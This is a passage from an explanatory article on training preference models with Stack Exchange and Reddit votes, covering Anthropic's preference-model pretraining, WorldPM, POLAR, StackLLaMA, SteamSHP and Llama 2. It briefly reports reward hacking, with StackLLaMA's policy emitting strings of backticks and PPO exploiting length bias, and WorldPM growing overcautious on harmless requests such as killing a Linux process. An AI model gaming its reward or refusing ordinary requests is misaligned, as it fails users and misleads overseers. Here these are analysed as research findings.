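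In another experiment, the researchers kept the favoured comment from each Reddit pair but replaced the other with text from a language model they had trained to imitate favoured comments. PMP on these pairs worked significantly better for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries, with no consistent difference for moral judgements.

They suspected this was because all the wrong answers in HellaSwag, and many of the summaries, were machine-written. In that case, the model may have benefited from learning to spot machine-written text. That skill would be of little use for rating an assistant's responses, since a machine writes all of them.

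None of the tuning sets contained conversations with an assistant. The summaries came closest, because people had compared them for overall quality. The researchers also didn't use any of these preference models for RLHF. Their results show that PMP can reduce the number of comparisons a preference model needs for summaries, HellaSwag and moral judgements, but not that it leads to a better assistant.

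### PMP in Anthropic's 2022 assistant

Anthropic used PMP to build an assistant the following year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to converse with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers asking for help chose the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one. The researchers applied PMP to all the preference models, again from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then tuned them on these choices.

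Bai and colleagues' dataset was far larger than those with which PMP had helped most in 2021. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and later rounds brought the total to about 162,000. The 2021 results suggest that PMP would add less with so much tuning data, but they don't compare their preference models with versions that skipped it. They list only collecting human feedback, preference modelling and RLHF as essential steps, though they may have counted PMP as part of preference modelling.

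The results therefore can't confidently be credited to votes. The best preference model chose the better response in 86 per cent of the comparisons in Anthropic's 2021 test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group reported that people averaged 75 per cent on the same test. Bai and colleagues plausibly attribute their model's performance to the crowdworkers' data, but the model was also trained on millions of public pairs.

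Its most confident mistakes were about honesty. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over a response that admitted not knowing how the elections work and suggested a web search. The researchers suggest this happened because a person had written the false answer, whereas the crowdworkers had compared only machine-written responses. PMP may also have contributed, though nobody tested this. People who don't know the answer to a Stack Exchange question have little reason to say so, and voters have little reason to reward them if they do.

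Stack Exchange also influenced the language model that RLHF started from. The researchers used a long prompt of example conversations to make a model behave like a polite assistant, then trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt. Half of the training text came from Stack Exchange, with each question formatted as a person's request and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply.

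They then checked whether models trained with RLHF could distinguish popular Stack Overflow answers from unpopular ones. For each model, they measured how much higher the average per-token probability was for popular answers than for unpopular ones. The gap was consistently larger after RLHF than in a model trained only to predict text and Python code, although the RLHF models were worse at predicting the answers overall.

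Crowdworkers and Stack Overflow voters may like similar things, but this test isn't independent evidence that they do. The preference model had already trained on Stack Exchange votes, and RLHF could have passed the voters' preferences on to the language model.

### The middle stage without votes

Other developers adopted PMP, though not always with votes. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), from Alibaba, describes PMP on a large set of comparisons followed by tuning on better-quality ones, but doesn't identify the sources of the larger set. It does give accuracy after each stage:

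| Test comparisons | After PMP | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own, from models before RLHF | 62.68 | 74.78 |
| Qwen's own, including models after RLHF | 61.62 | 69.71 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data, first round | 76.52 | 73.98 |
| Stanford's Reddit votes (SHP) | 60.05 | 60.10 |

Tuning greatly improved the model's accuracy on Qwen's own comparisons but slightly reduced it on Anthropic's. So PMP gave the model some general ability but was no substitute for comparisons made for the task. The table doesn't show how a model without PMP would have done.

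Cheng and colleagues did run that comparison, on a smaller scale and without votes. They wanted preference models for four domains, including business and academia, and had ChatGPT write the preferred answers in the style of each. A model based on Meta's language model LLaMA averaged 77.9 per cent accuracy when they tuned it directly on these answers, and 83.1 per cent when they first trained it on about 90,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. An intermediate stage can thus help without votes and with far fewer pairs than Askell and colleagues used. Adding two more datasets to this stage, however, lowered the average to 82.2 per cent.

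The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, also describes using PMP, but with public preference datasets. The developers trained a separate preference model on each dataset and kept only the datasets whose models did well on the company's own tests.

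## What happened when vote training was scaled to 15 million pairs

Askell and colleagues showed that pretraining on votes can reduce the number of purpose-made comparisons a preference model needs, but they did not show how this benefit changes as the vote data grows. Wang and colleagues studied that question in May 2025. For WorldPM ("World Preference Modeling"), they collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, or roughly 30 billion tokens, and used them to train preference models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, all starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models.

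WorldPM describes its method as the "binary" one from 2021, but its loss compares the two answers directly. Askell and colleagues called this ranked training and found it less effective than binarisation. WorldPM also describes training with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, without the language-modelling loss that PMP had needed in 2021.

### Choosing a forum

Wang and colleagues compared sources by training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and the general question-and-answer site Quora. They trained another model on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the five benchmarks used in their test of vote gaps. Guessing would give 50.

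| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM, for comparison | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange data gave the best results on every benchmark, often by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues credit the site's strict moderation. Noisy labels probably explain much of Quora's deficit, because the deficit almost disappeared when the researchers filtered Quora's pairs with an existing preference model.

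ArmoRM is an open preference model of similar size. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2*. A model trained on a similar number of pairs from Stack Exchange votes did better than ArmoRM on two benchmarks and worse on three. The comparison is rough because the two models started from different language models, but this is a good result for data that nobody made to train preference models.

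More surprisingly, a model trained only on votes on mathematical questions did almost as well on general conversation as one trained on votes from the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. The result also fits a more modest explanation. Qwen2.5 had already learned a great deal about good and bad writing from ordinary text, and it may need only some reasonably clean pairs, on almost any subject, to learn to express that knowledge as a rating.

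### What improved with more pairs

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used only Stack Exchange data and showed each pair to the model once. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets as training went on to see whether it followed a power law, in which every doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same percentage. The results depended on what each test set measured.

Three of the test sets, which the paper calls adversarial, test whether a model can detect flaws in a response that looks good. For example, two responses explaining why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains might be identical, except that one says water boils at a lower temperature there and the other says higher. Other pairs set a correct response against a polished one that answers a different question. On all three sets, the loss fell as a power law for all three model sizes.

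Six objective sets use questions with checkable answers. A typical pair has two programs written for the same task, one that passes the tests and one that fails. The sets cover programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and following exact instructions. Here the size of the model mattered:

- The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six.
- The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one programming set and on following instructions, but got worse on the other programming set and on difficult science questions.
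- The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

Wang and colleagues call this an emergent ability. The experiment can't show whether it appears suddenly or gradually, because it covered only three model sizes, with a tenfold gap between the largest two. The benefit of size is also fairly unsurprising. Training on votes may teach a model that correct answers tend to win, but that helps only if the model can tell which answer is correct, and small models often can't.

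The remaining three sets, which the paper calls subjective, record which response a judge preferred. The judges were chatbot users in one set, trained annotators in another (HelpSteer2) and GPT-4 in the third. The loss on these sets soon stopped falling, and in some cases rose.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a model can have a higher loss because it judged the responses correctly. A user asked a chatbot to prove or disprove that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. One response offered a proof, and the other gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user preferred the false proof. WorldPM rated the proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which gives the user's choice a probability of only 7 per cent and a loss of 2.67. A model that couldn't follow the mathematics and rated both responses equally would have had a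 loss of 0.69. Wang and colleagues chose this example to make their point, so it doesn't show how often users make such mistakes.

Loss can also rise without any change in which response a model rates higher. As training continues, a model's ratings may spread further apart, making its predictions more confident. On pairs where people's choices are close to random, this added confidence only increases the loss.

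The safety tests gave mixed results. The models learned to recognise harmful content, and that ability then levelled off. Late in training, however, the loss rose on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux server. Wang and colleagues read this as growing caution, suggesting that a seemingly innocent question, such as one about weapons in a game, could have harmful uses elsewhere. That reading seems generous, because the models' behaviour looks like a simple error.

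They also report what they call "a moment of epiphany". After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped as its gradients (the quantities that determine how training changes the parameters) briefly spiked. They think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. They may be right, but one event in one training run is weak evidence, and a change in the data could produce something similar.

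### Length comes first

Wang and colleagues suspected that style explained the flat results on the subjective tests, so they examined its effect on the models by dividing some unseen Stack Exchange pairs into those where the longer answer had won the vote and those where the shorter one had. Very early in training, the model was right on 82 per cent of the first group but only 57 per cent of the second. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while on the second it rose slowly, by about the same amount with each doubling of the data.

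So the model first relied on length, the kind of trivial clue that Askell and colleagues had suspected. It can then learn little more except from pairs where length predicts the wrong preference.

To measure how much the model relied on length, Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. When the two answers appear in random order, it is simply

φ = share of pairs in which the two variables agree − share in which they disagree

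Suppose the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the votes. The correlation between winning and being longer is then 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. A model with the early accuracies above would choose the longer answer in 82 per cent of the pairs where it won and 43 per cent of the pairs where it lost, or 66 per cent of all pairs. The correlation between being chosen by the model and being longer would be 0.33, so the model would favour longer answers more strongly than the voters did.

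Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The models' choices correlated more strongly with length than the voters' did, but the excess tended to shrink with more training and with larger models. Formatting showed the same pattern more weakly.

### Does style explain the flat results?

If WorldPM becomes less fond of length while the judges in the subjective tests still like it, its results could suffer even as its judgement improves. To test this, Wang and colleagues used style control. For each pair of responses, they measured four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of lists, headings and pieces of bold text. They expressed each difference as a proportion:

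z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

They put the four differences on a common scale and added them to the difference D between the model's two ratings:

R = α × D + β1 × z1 + β2 × z2 + β3 × z3 + β4 × z4

A regression chooses α and the four β values that best predict the judges' choices, and R then replaces D in the Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose response A has 300 tokens and B has 100, so z for length is 0.5. The model scores A one point below B, so D is −1 and A has a 27 per cent chance of winning. If α is 1, β for length is 1.6 and formatting has no effect, R is −1 + 0.8, or −0.2, and A's chance rises to 45 per cent. If the judge chose A, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.80. Style control in effect accounts for the judges' preference for length, so the loss doesn't penalize a model for lacking that preference. However, it doesn't distinguish between judges liking length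 for its own sake and liking longer responses because they contain more useful information.

For the comparison without style control, the researchers set every β to zero but still fitted α. Because α rescales the ratings, fitting it also removes most of the effect of a model simply becoming more confident.

Style control considerably changed the results on the choices of chatbot users and GPT-4, and the effect grew with training and model size. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, an advantage that was not visible in the raw results, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's choices.

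Even with style control, training on more pairs did not steadily improve scores on the subjective tests. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that the voters and the judges disagree about more than style.

The HelpSteer2 results make style an even less likely explanation. The dataset's trained annotators followed detailed guidelines, and controlling for style barely changed the results on their choices. If style were the main obstacle, more training should have helped most visibly on HelpSteer2, but it didn't help there either.

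The documentation for the released model, Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, offers a broader explanation. A subjective choice averages many qualities, so a model can improve on some and get worse on others without any visible overall change. This is plausible but hard to test without measuring the qualities separately. HelpSteer2 rates correctness separately, and Wang and colleagues found that the results for correctness stayed close to those for helpfulness. If averaging had hidden the progress they saw on objective tests, some of it should have appeared in the correctness results.

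Best-of-N sampling also supports their view. They had a Qwen2.5 model write 256 responses to each prompt, used WorldPM to pick one, and tested its picks on two benchmarks judged by another language model. As training went on, WorldPM picked shorter responses. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to choose the best output "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM did best after only 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to look for helpful, relevant and concise responses, results improved until about 10 million pairs.

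The judge's instructions can therefore change the apparent best amount of vote training by a factor of more than 15. Style is probably part of the reason. But the Arena-Hard judge must also write its own answer first and look for mistakes, so some of the later improvement may be the same gain in correctness that appeared on the objective tests.

A simpler possibility is that voters and chatbot users share some general preferences, which a model learns from the first few million pairs. It would then mostly learn what Stack Exchange voters in particular like from the rest. That would explain why direct results on the subjective tests levelled off at around 3 million pairs, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

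### Tuning on top of the votes

Askell and colleagues saw the clearest benefit from PMP with fewer than about 10,000 tuning comparisons. Wang and colleagues tried one dataset below that size, HelpSteer2 with 7,000 comparisons, and two above it, UltraFeedback with 100,000 and RLHFlow with 800,000. They tuned each model twice on each dataset, once starting from WorldPM and once from the ordinary language model.

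The averages below, calculated from their style-controlled results for the 72-billion-parameter model, show how many percentage points of accuracy the vote training added.

| Kind of test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3 tests) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
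| Safety (4 tests) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The benefit of vote training mostly shrinks as the tuning data grows. With 7,000 comparisons, accuracy on one set of programming pairs rose from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent, but with 800,000 it rose only from 72.2 to 73.5. The three datasets also differ in content and quality, so size may not fully explain the trend. Still, the gain of more than three points on objective tests after 100,000 comparisons is much larger than the 2021 results would have suggested.

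The 7-billion-parameter model gained less on objective tests with the smallest dataset, 2.6 points on average, but kept more of its gain with the largest, 1.6 points. Its most striking improvement was on adversarial tests, where, after tuning on HelpSteer2, vote training raised its average accuracy by about 15 points without style control but only about 5 with it. Most of the 15-point gain seems to have come from a weaker bias toward long or heavily formatted answers. This should help in RLHF, where the language model picks up such biases.

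Wang and colleagues also tuned versions of the 72-billion-parameter model that had trained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. A substantial benefit already appeared at 5 million pairs, slightly fewer than the Stack Exchange pairs in the 2021 experiments. Objective results improved fairly steadily as the number of pairs increased further, while the other results fluctuated.

### The effect on an assistant

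Wang and colleagues also compared assistants trained with and without the help of votes, which the Anthropic papers hadn't done. They trained one 72-billion-parameter preference model on votes and then on Alibaba's own comparisons, and another of the same size on the comparisons alone. They then used each for RLHF on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

The RLHF method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the language model write several responses to each prompt. If the preference model gives a response the rating r, the method calculates

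advantage = (r − average rating in the group) / standard deviation of the group's ratings

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting version.

| Test of the resulting assistant | Without vote training | With vote training |
|---|---|---|
| In-house: mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
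| In-house: code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| In-house: open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| In-house: creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| In-house: following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Every result improved, which is the best evidence so far that votes can help produce a better assistant. But the largest gains are on in-house tests that outsiders can't inspect, and scores on two of the three public tests barely improved, perhaps because they had little room to rise. Wang and colleagues also don't say how many of Alibaba's own comparisons they used, which matters a lot because the benefit shrank in the tuning experiments.

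Wang and colleagues released the 72-billion-parameter model in May 2025, along with the three versions tuned on public datasets. Qwen recommends tuning the base model for a specific task before use. The release let others compare vote training with different ways of preparing a preference model.

### Large-scale pretraining without votes

WorldPM's most direct rival, a method called POLAR, appeared two months later in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). POLAR needs no human judgements during pretraining. Three Fudan University researchers worked on both projects.

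POLAR trains a model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. Each training example has a prompt, two responses from one language model (A1 and A2) and one from another (B1). The loss is

loss = −ln(sigmoid(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1)))

Here r(A1, A2) is a rating of how well A2 matches A1. Training pushes it above the rating for B1, so the model learns to detect many kinds of differences between responses without learning which are good. Afterwards, people rank three responses to a prompt, the best becomes the reference, and the model learns to rate the second-best as a closer match to it than the worst.

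Dou and colleagues then used POLAR and several ordinary preference models, including the version of WorldPM tuned on UltraFeedback, for RLHF on four language models. The figures are averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Language model | Before RLHF | With WorldPM (72 billion parameters) | With POLAR (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
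| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

WorldPM improved all four and beat the other ordinary preference models each time, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. It was also at least two and a half times as large as any of them, so its lead may be partly due to size rather than vote training.

POLAR did even better with a tenth of the parameters, but it needs a good reference answer to every prompt, which the ordinary preference models did not use during RLHF. Dou and colleagues tested the effect of references on InternLM3, where a 7-billion-parameter preference model with neither references nor POLAR's pretraining brought the average to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the pretraining as well raised it to 63.2. References therefore explain part of POLAR's lead over WorldPM on that model, but probably not most of it. Votes still have an advantage for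 open-ended questions, where good references are expensive.

POLAR's loss also follows a power law. For models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, Dou and colleagues found that

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 9 per cent. This is the loss on POLAR's own task of telling language models apart, however, whereas Wang and colleagues measured theirs on outside tests. A smooth curve on the pretraining task doesn't guarantee better judgements of helpfulness.

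Other work also suggests that adding more pairs may not be enough by itself. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to their training data and saw no improvement over their initial model, while pairs they had checked and corrected kept helping. They consider this partly consistent with WorldPM's flat results on subjective evaluations. Over 99 per cent of their full collection includes machine-written prompts or responses, so this isn't a test of votes, but it suggests that the flattening isn't peculiar to Stack Exchange.

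The benefit of larger models is also uncertain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared preference models that return a single number, as WorldPM does, with generative ones, which write out a judgement. The single-number models were better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. WorldPM's gains from size were clearest on objective tests, where a generative model can work through the problem before deciding.

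Some researchers have looked for data sources even cheaper than votes, or closer to how people use assistants. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained preference models on the beginnings and endings of web documents, with no human labels. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages, less than a thousandth of WorldPM's data, produced steady gains on two versions of RewardBench. *WildReward* (2026) instead trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on people's real conversations with chatbots.

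Benchmark accuracy may be a poor way to choose between these methods. In Dou and colleagues' tests, POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well, but the larger one produced clearly better assistants. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), whose models rate image captions and generated images without human preference labels, likewise found that a model's rank on benchmarks didn't predict its rank in best-of-N sampling.

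## Open vote datasets and the models trained on them

Wang and colleagues assembled their 15 million pairs themselves, but a smaller project can start from pairs that somebody else has already made. Hugging Face and Stanford both released such datasets in 2023:

| Dataset | Pairs | Where the votes come from |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange Paired | 10 to 100 million | Stack Exchange sites |
| SHP | 385,000 | 18 Reddit forums |
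| SHP-2 | 4.8 million | 70 Reddit forums and 59 Stack Exchange sites |

Hugging Face made StackExchange Paired by converting the answers from HTML to Markdown, pairing them and shuffling the pairs. It recommends the dataset for preference learning and gives no warnings about it. PyTorch's *stack_exchange_paired_dataset* documents a single command that loads the pairs in torchtune, a library for fine-tuning language models.

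### What is in SHP and SHP-2

The Stanford researchers chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions, value helpful replies and expect answers to have some objective basis. The engineering forum supplies the most pairs, 63,000, but the cooking and baking forums together supply about a quarter of the dataset. Another 33,000 pairs are about fictional worlds, more than twice as many as come from the general science forum.

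Reddit makes it difficult to download more than a forum's top 1,000 posts, so the researchers searched for 25 posts similar to each of those, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per forum. As a result, SHP leans towards popular questions and ones that resemble them.

One pair that *SHP-2* reproduces with its scores illustrates what people vote for. Someone with ten pounds of raspberries asks a cooking forum how to separate them into individual seeds. The preferred comment, which scored 340, suggests an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue. The other scored 166 without answering the question. In it, the commenter explains that raspberry stains on a dress will fade and hopes that "she" gets nice photos of them first. The label is right for this pair, but 166 would have been a higher score than most serious answers get on a quieter page. The preferred comment was posted two seconds after the other,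 which satisfies Stanford's rule that the preferred comment must be the later one.

The Stanford researchers warn that the preferred comment in SHP isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. The history forum, where moderators expect citations, is an exception. The researchers also advise against using the data to teach a model what is harmful, because they left out the toxic material it would need to learn from. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Because Reddit shows scores publicly, early votes can also influence later ones.

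They also warn that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one, for example when it is trained on cooking and tested on cars. This seems at odds with WorldPM, where a model trained on votes on mathematical questions learned almost as much about general conversation as one trained on votes from the whole network. But Wang and colleagues mostly tested whether their models could recognise better responses from chatbots, whereas predicting votes on a car forum also requires some knowledge of what its regulars like. The Stanford advice is also based on smaller, older models.

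### StackLLaMA, step by step

The best-known use of StackExchange Paired is StackLLaMA, which Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and colleagues at Hugging Face built in 2023 to show how RLHF works from start to finish. They began with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model. Ordinary training of a model that size takes at least 70 gigabytes of memory, because each parameter needs two bytes for its value and eight for the optimiser's records. To use less memory, they stored the original parameters in one byte each, left them fixed, and trained only small added layers called adapters. This takes roughly 1.2 to 1.4 gigabytes per billion parameters, or under 10 gigabytes in total.

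In the first stage, the developers trained LLaMA for a few thousand steps to predict the next token of each question and answer in a subset of the Stack Exchange data. To avoid wasting computation on short texts, they joined many texts end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into pieces of equal length. After this stage, the model could produce text that resembled an answer on the site.

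In the second stage, a preference model was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss in a single pass over 100,000 pairs, and another 50,000 were set aside for testing. The full dataset has at least 10 million pairs, so a shortage of votes didn't limit the size of the training set.

The third stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the model's behaviour. The preference model's rating wasn't the whole reward, however. The developers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the imitation stage:

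reward = r − λ × KL

Here r is the rating, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two versions of the model behave. A developer can estimate it by dividing each token's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm, and adding up the results over the whole answer. A token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.30 adds ln(3), or 1.10. With λ at 0.04, a typical value, 25 such tokens reduce the reward by 1.1 points.

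The penalty is there because a language model can learn to produce answers that the preference model rates highly but no person would want. In some StackLLaMA training runs, the reward suddenly jumped, and the developers found that the answers were mostly repeated strings of three backticks, which mark the start and end of a block of code. *StackLlama*, the developers' guide to the project, explains that answers containing code usually ranked higher on the site and that the preference model had learned this pattern. The developers saw the problem fairly rarely and expected the penalty to generally counteract it.

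An accuracy test on held-out pairs would probably have missed this flaw, because people wrote all the answers in those pairs and hardly anyone posts an answer made only of backticks. Favouring code may even have improved the preference model's accuracy on real answers. It became a fault once PPO was used to maximise the reward.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, rebuilt the pipeline with the same library, another 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared answers from before and after PPO and preferred the later ones 58 per cent of the time, a real but modest improvement. PPO did just as well when the researchers replaced the preference model with a reward for reaching a target length.

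Hugging Face offered its final model, *Llama-se-rl-peft*, as a demonstration, not as a substitute for human expertise. It warns in the model's documentation that the model may give wrong answers or copy answers from Stack Exchange verbatim. Copying is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because Stack Exchange content carries a Creative Commons licence that requires credit to the author. Hugging Face also notes that most respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey described themselves as White or European, male and aged 25 to 34. In the documentation for the preference model, *Llama-se-rm-peft*, it adds that developers should consider how far the people who wrote the data differ from the people who will use the model.

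### What an accuracy of 70 per cent means

The preference model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Stack Exchange votes agreed with the label on 70 per cent of unseen pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even a good model would score below 100 per cent, because the answer with more votes isn't always the better one, and the model's score drops whenever it disagrees with a bad label.

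Suppose that well-informed readers could say which answer in each pair is really better. Let q be the share of pairs in which the label picks that answer, and a the share in which the model does. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The first part covers pairs where both are right, and the second covers pairs where both are wrong and therefore agree. If q is 0.75, a model that picks the better answer nine times out of ten (a = 0.90) would have a measured accuracy of 0.675 + 0.025, or just 70 per cent. Even a perfect model would reach only 75 per cent.

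There is little reason to think that the model's mistakes are independent of the voters'. The model learned from the same kind of votes that the test uses, so it may have learned whatever misleads the voters. Without independence, we can infer much less from a measured accuracy of 70 per cent. In a test of 100 pairs, 25 of them with wrong labels, the model could at one extreme repeat all 25 of the voters' mistakes and agree with 45 of the correct labels. It would then pick the better answer only 45 times, which is worse than guessing. At the other extreme, it could avoid all 25 mistakes and agree with 70 of the correct labels, so it would pick the better answer 95 times.

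Both extremes are unlikely, but narrowing the range requires judgements from a source other than the votes, and a larger test set of the same kind wouldn't help. There is some evidence that StackLLaMA-style models reproduce the voters' habits. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent.

Similar figures are also common for preference models trained on purpose-made data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the 2024 study that introduced the PPE benchmarks, compared preference models with the choices of real chatbot users. On English prompts, it reports an accuracy of 63.4 per cent for InternLM2-7B-Reward and 58.4 per cent for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Yet the Skywork model's ranking of language models was much closer to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.84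 for the InternLM2 model.

A preference model can be wrong about many individual pairs and still be useful, provided its errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The same should hold for errors in votes. Chance differences in traffic do limited damage because they favour different answers in different places, but a consistent preference for code blocks or long answers doesn't cancel out, and PPO will train the model to exploit it.

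### The SteamSHP models

Stanford's SteamSHP preference models are an early attempt to turn Reddit votes into a general tool for judging text. The researchers started from Google's FLAN-T5 language models and trained versions with 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The training data combined SHP's vote-based preferences with Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness.

Unlike the preference models described so far, SteamSHP reads a post and two responses together, then writes the letter A or B. To rate a single response, a developer enters it as response A, enters a full stop as response B, and uses the probability that the model gives to the letter A as the rating. Almost any response is better than a full stop, so the ratings cluster between 0.8 and 1.0. In one example, a person has received 50 pounds of limes instead of five, and the advice to freeze the juice and zest in small quantities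 gets 0.819. Choosing between two responses by comparing their separate ratings is only 0.6 percentage points less accurate than entering them together.

The larger model, *SteamSHP-XL*, used 125,000 of the 392,000 available training examples, according to its documentation. The researchers applied the same score filter and five-pair cap as in their cooking experiment. They also left out examples they couldn't shorten to 500 tokens, because training failed on longer ones. They applied the same limit to the test data, which removed about a tenth of it, so the published accuracy doesn't measure performance on long answers.

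On the rest, the larger model agreed with the label 72.8 per cent of the time and the smaller one 72.0 per cent. The larger model's accuracy varied considerably by subject:

| Test data | Accuracy of the larger model |
|---|---|
| Legal advice | 80.7 |
| Physics | 80.0 |
| Academia | 74.4 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons | 73.1 |
| Engineering | 71.8 |
| Philosophy | 69.1 |
| Baking | 67.4 |

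With about 1,000 test pairs for legal advice and 1,500 for baking, the gap in accuracy between them is too large to be chance. The legal votes may be better labels, but the gap could also arise because baking votes depend more on personal taste, such as how much sugar to use, or because legal questions attract bad answers that are easy to recognise. The result for Anthropic's comparisons is perhaps the most informative, because the model predicted them no more accurately than Reddit votes, even though crowdworkers made those choices deliberately, one conversation at a time.

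Researchers still use SteamSHP as a judge. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, published in March 2026, trains language models on the SHP forums for academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, and uses the smaller SteamSHP model to evaluate the models' answers. The larger SteamSHP model agreed with voters least on baking and philosophy, and the smaller one is slightly less accurate on average.

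This arrangement is also rather circular, because a judge trained on Reddit votes scores a language model that was itself trained on Reddit votes. If both have learned the same bias, the scores go up. The results may still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same data, but they are poor evidence that the answers became more helpful.

### Votes in Llama 2

StackLLaMA and SteamSHP were small projects, but Meta used votes in a commercial-scale assistant the same year. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists about 2.9 million comparisons for training preference models. Roughly 1.04 million came from Stack Exchange and 75,000 from SHP, together 38 per cent of the total. Meta's own annotators supplied about 1.4 million, and the rest came from other public datasets.

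Meta first used the public data to get its preference models working while it was still collecting its own comparisons. It then kept the public data in the mixture because the data didn't seem to do any harm, and the researchers thought it might help the models cope with unfamiliar responses and make them harder to exploit. These are weaker reasons for including the data than a reader might expect from its 38 per cent share. Meta also trained its helpfulness model on all its own helpfulness comparisons but only a sample of the public ones, so votes probably had less influence than a reader would expect from their number.

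Later disclosures were less informative. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that Meta reported 10 million samples for Llama 3's instruction tuning and preference modelling combined, with no further detail. They make the same complaint about most leading developers. Many of these companies' training mixtures could still include votes without anyone outside knowing.

### Paid raters, AI judges and tests

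HelpSteer2 is a good example of the paid ratings a developer can use instead of votes. Wang, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, a different team from the one behind WorldPM, collected only 10,681 pairs, but at least three people rated every response. These annotators came from a pool of about 1,000 in the United States, and each gave marks from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness marks were more than two points apart, two more annotators rated the response.

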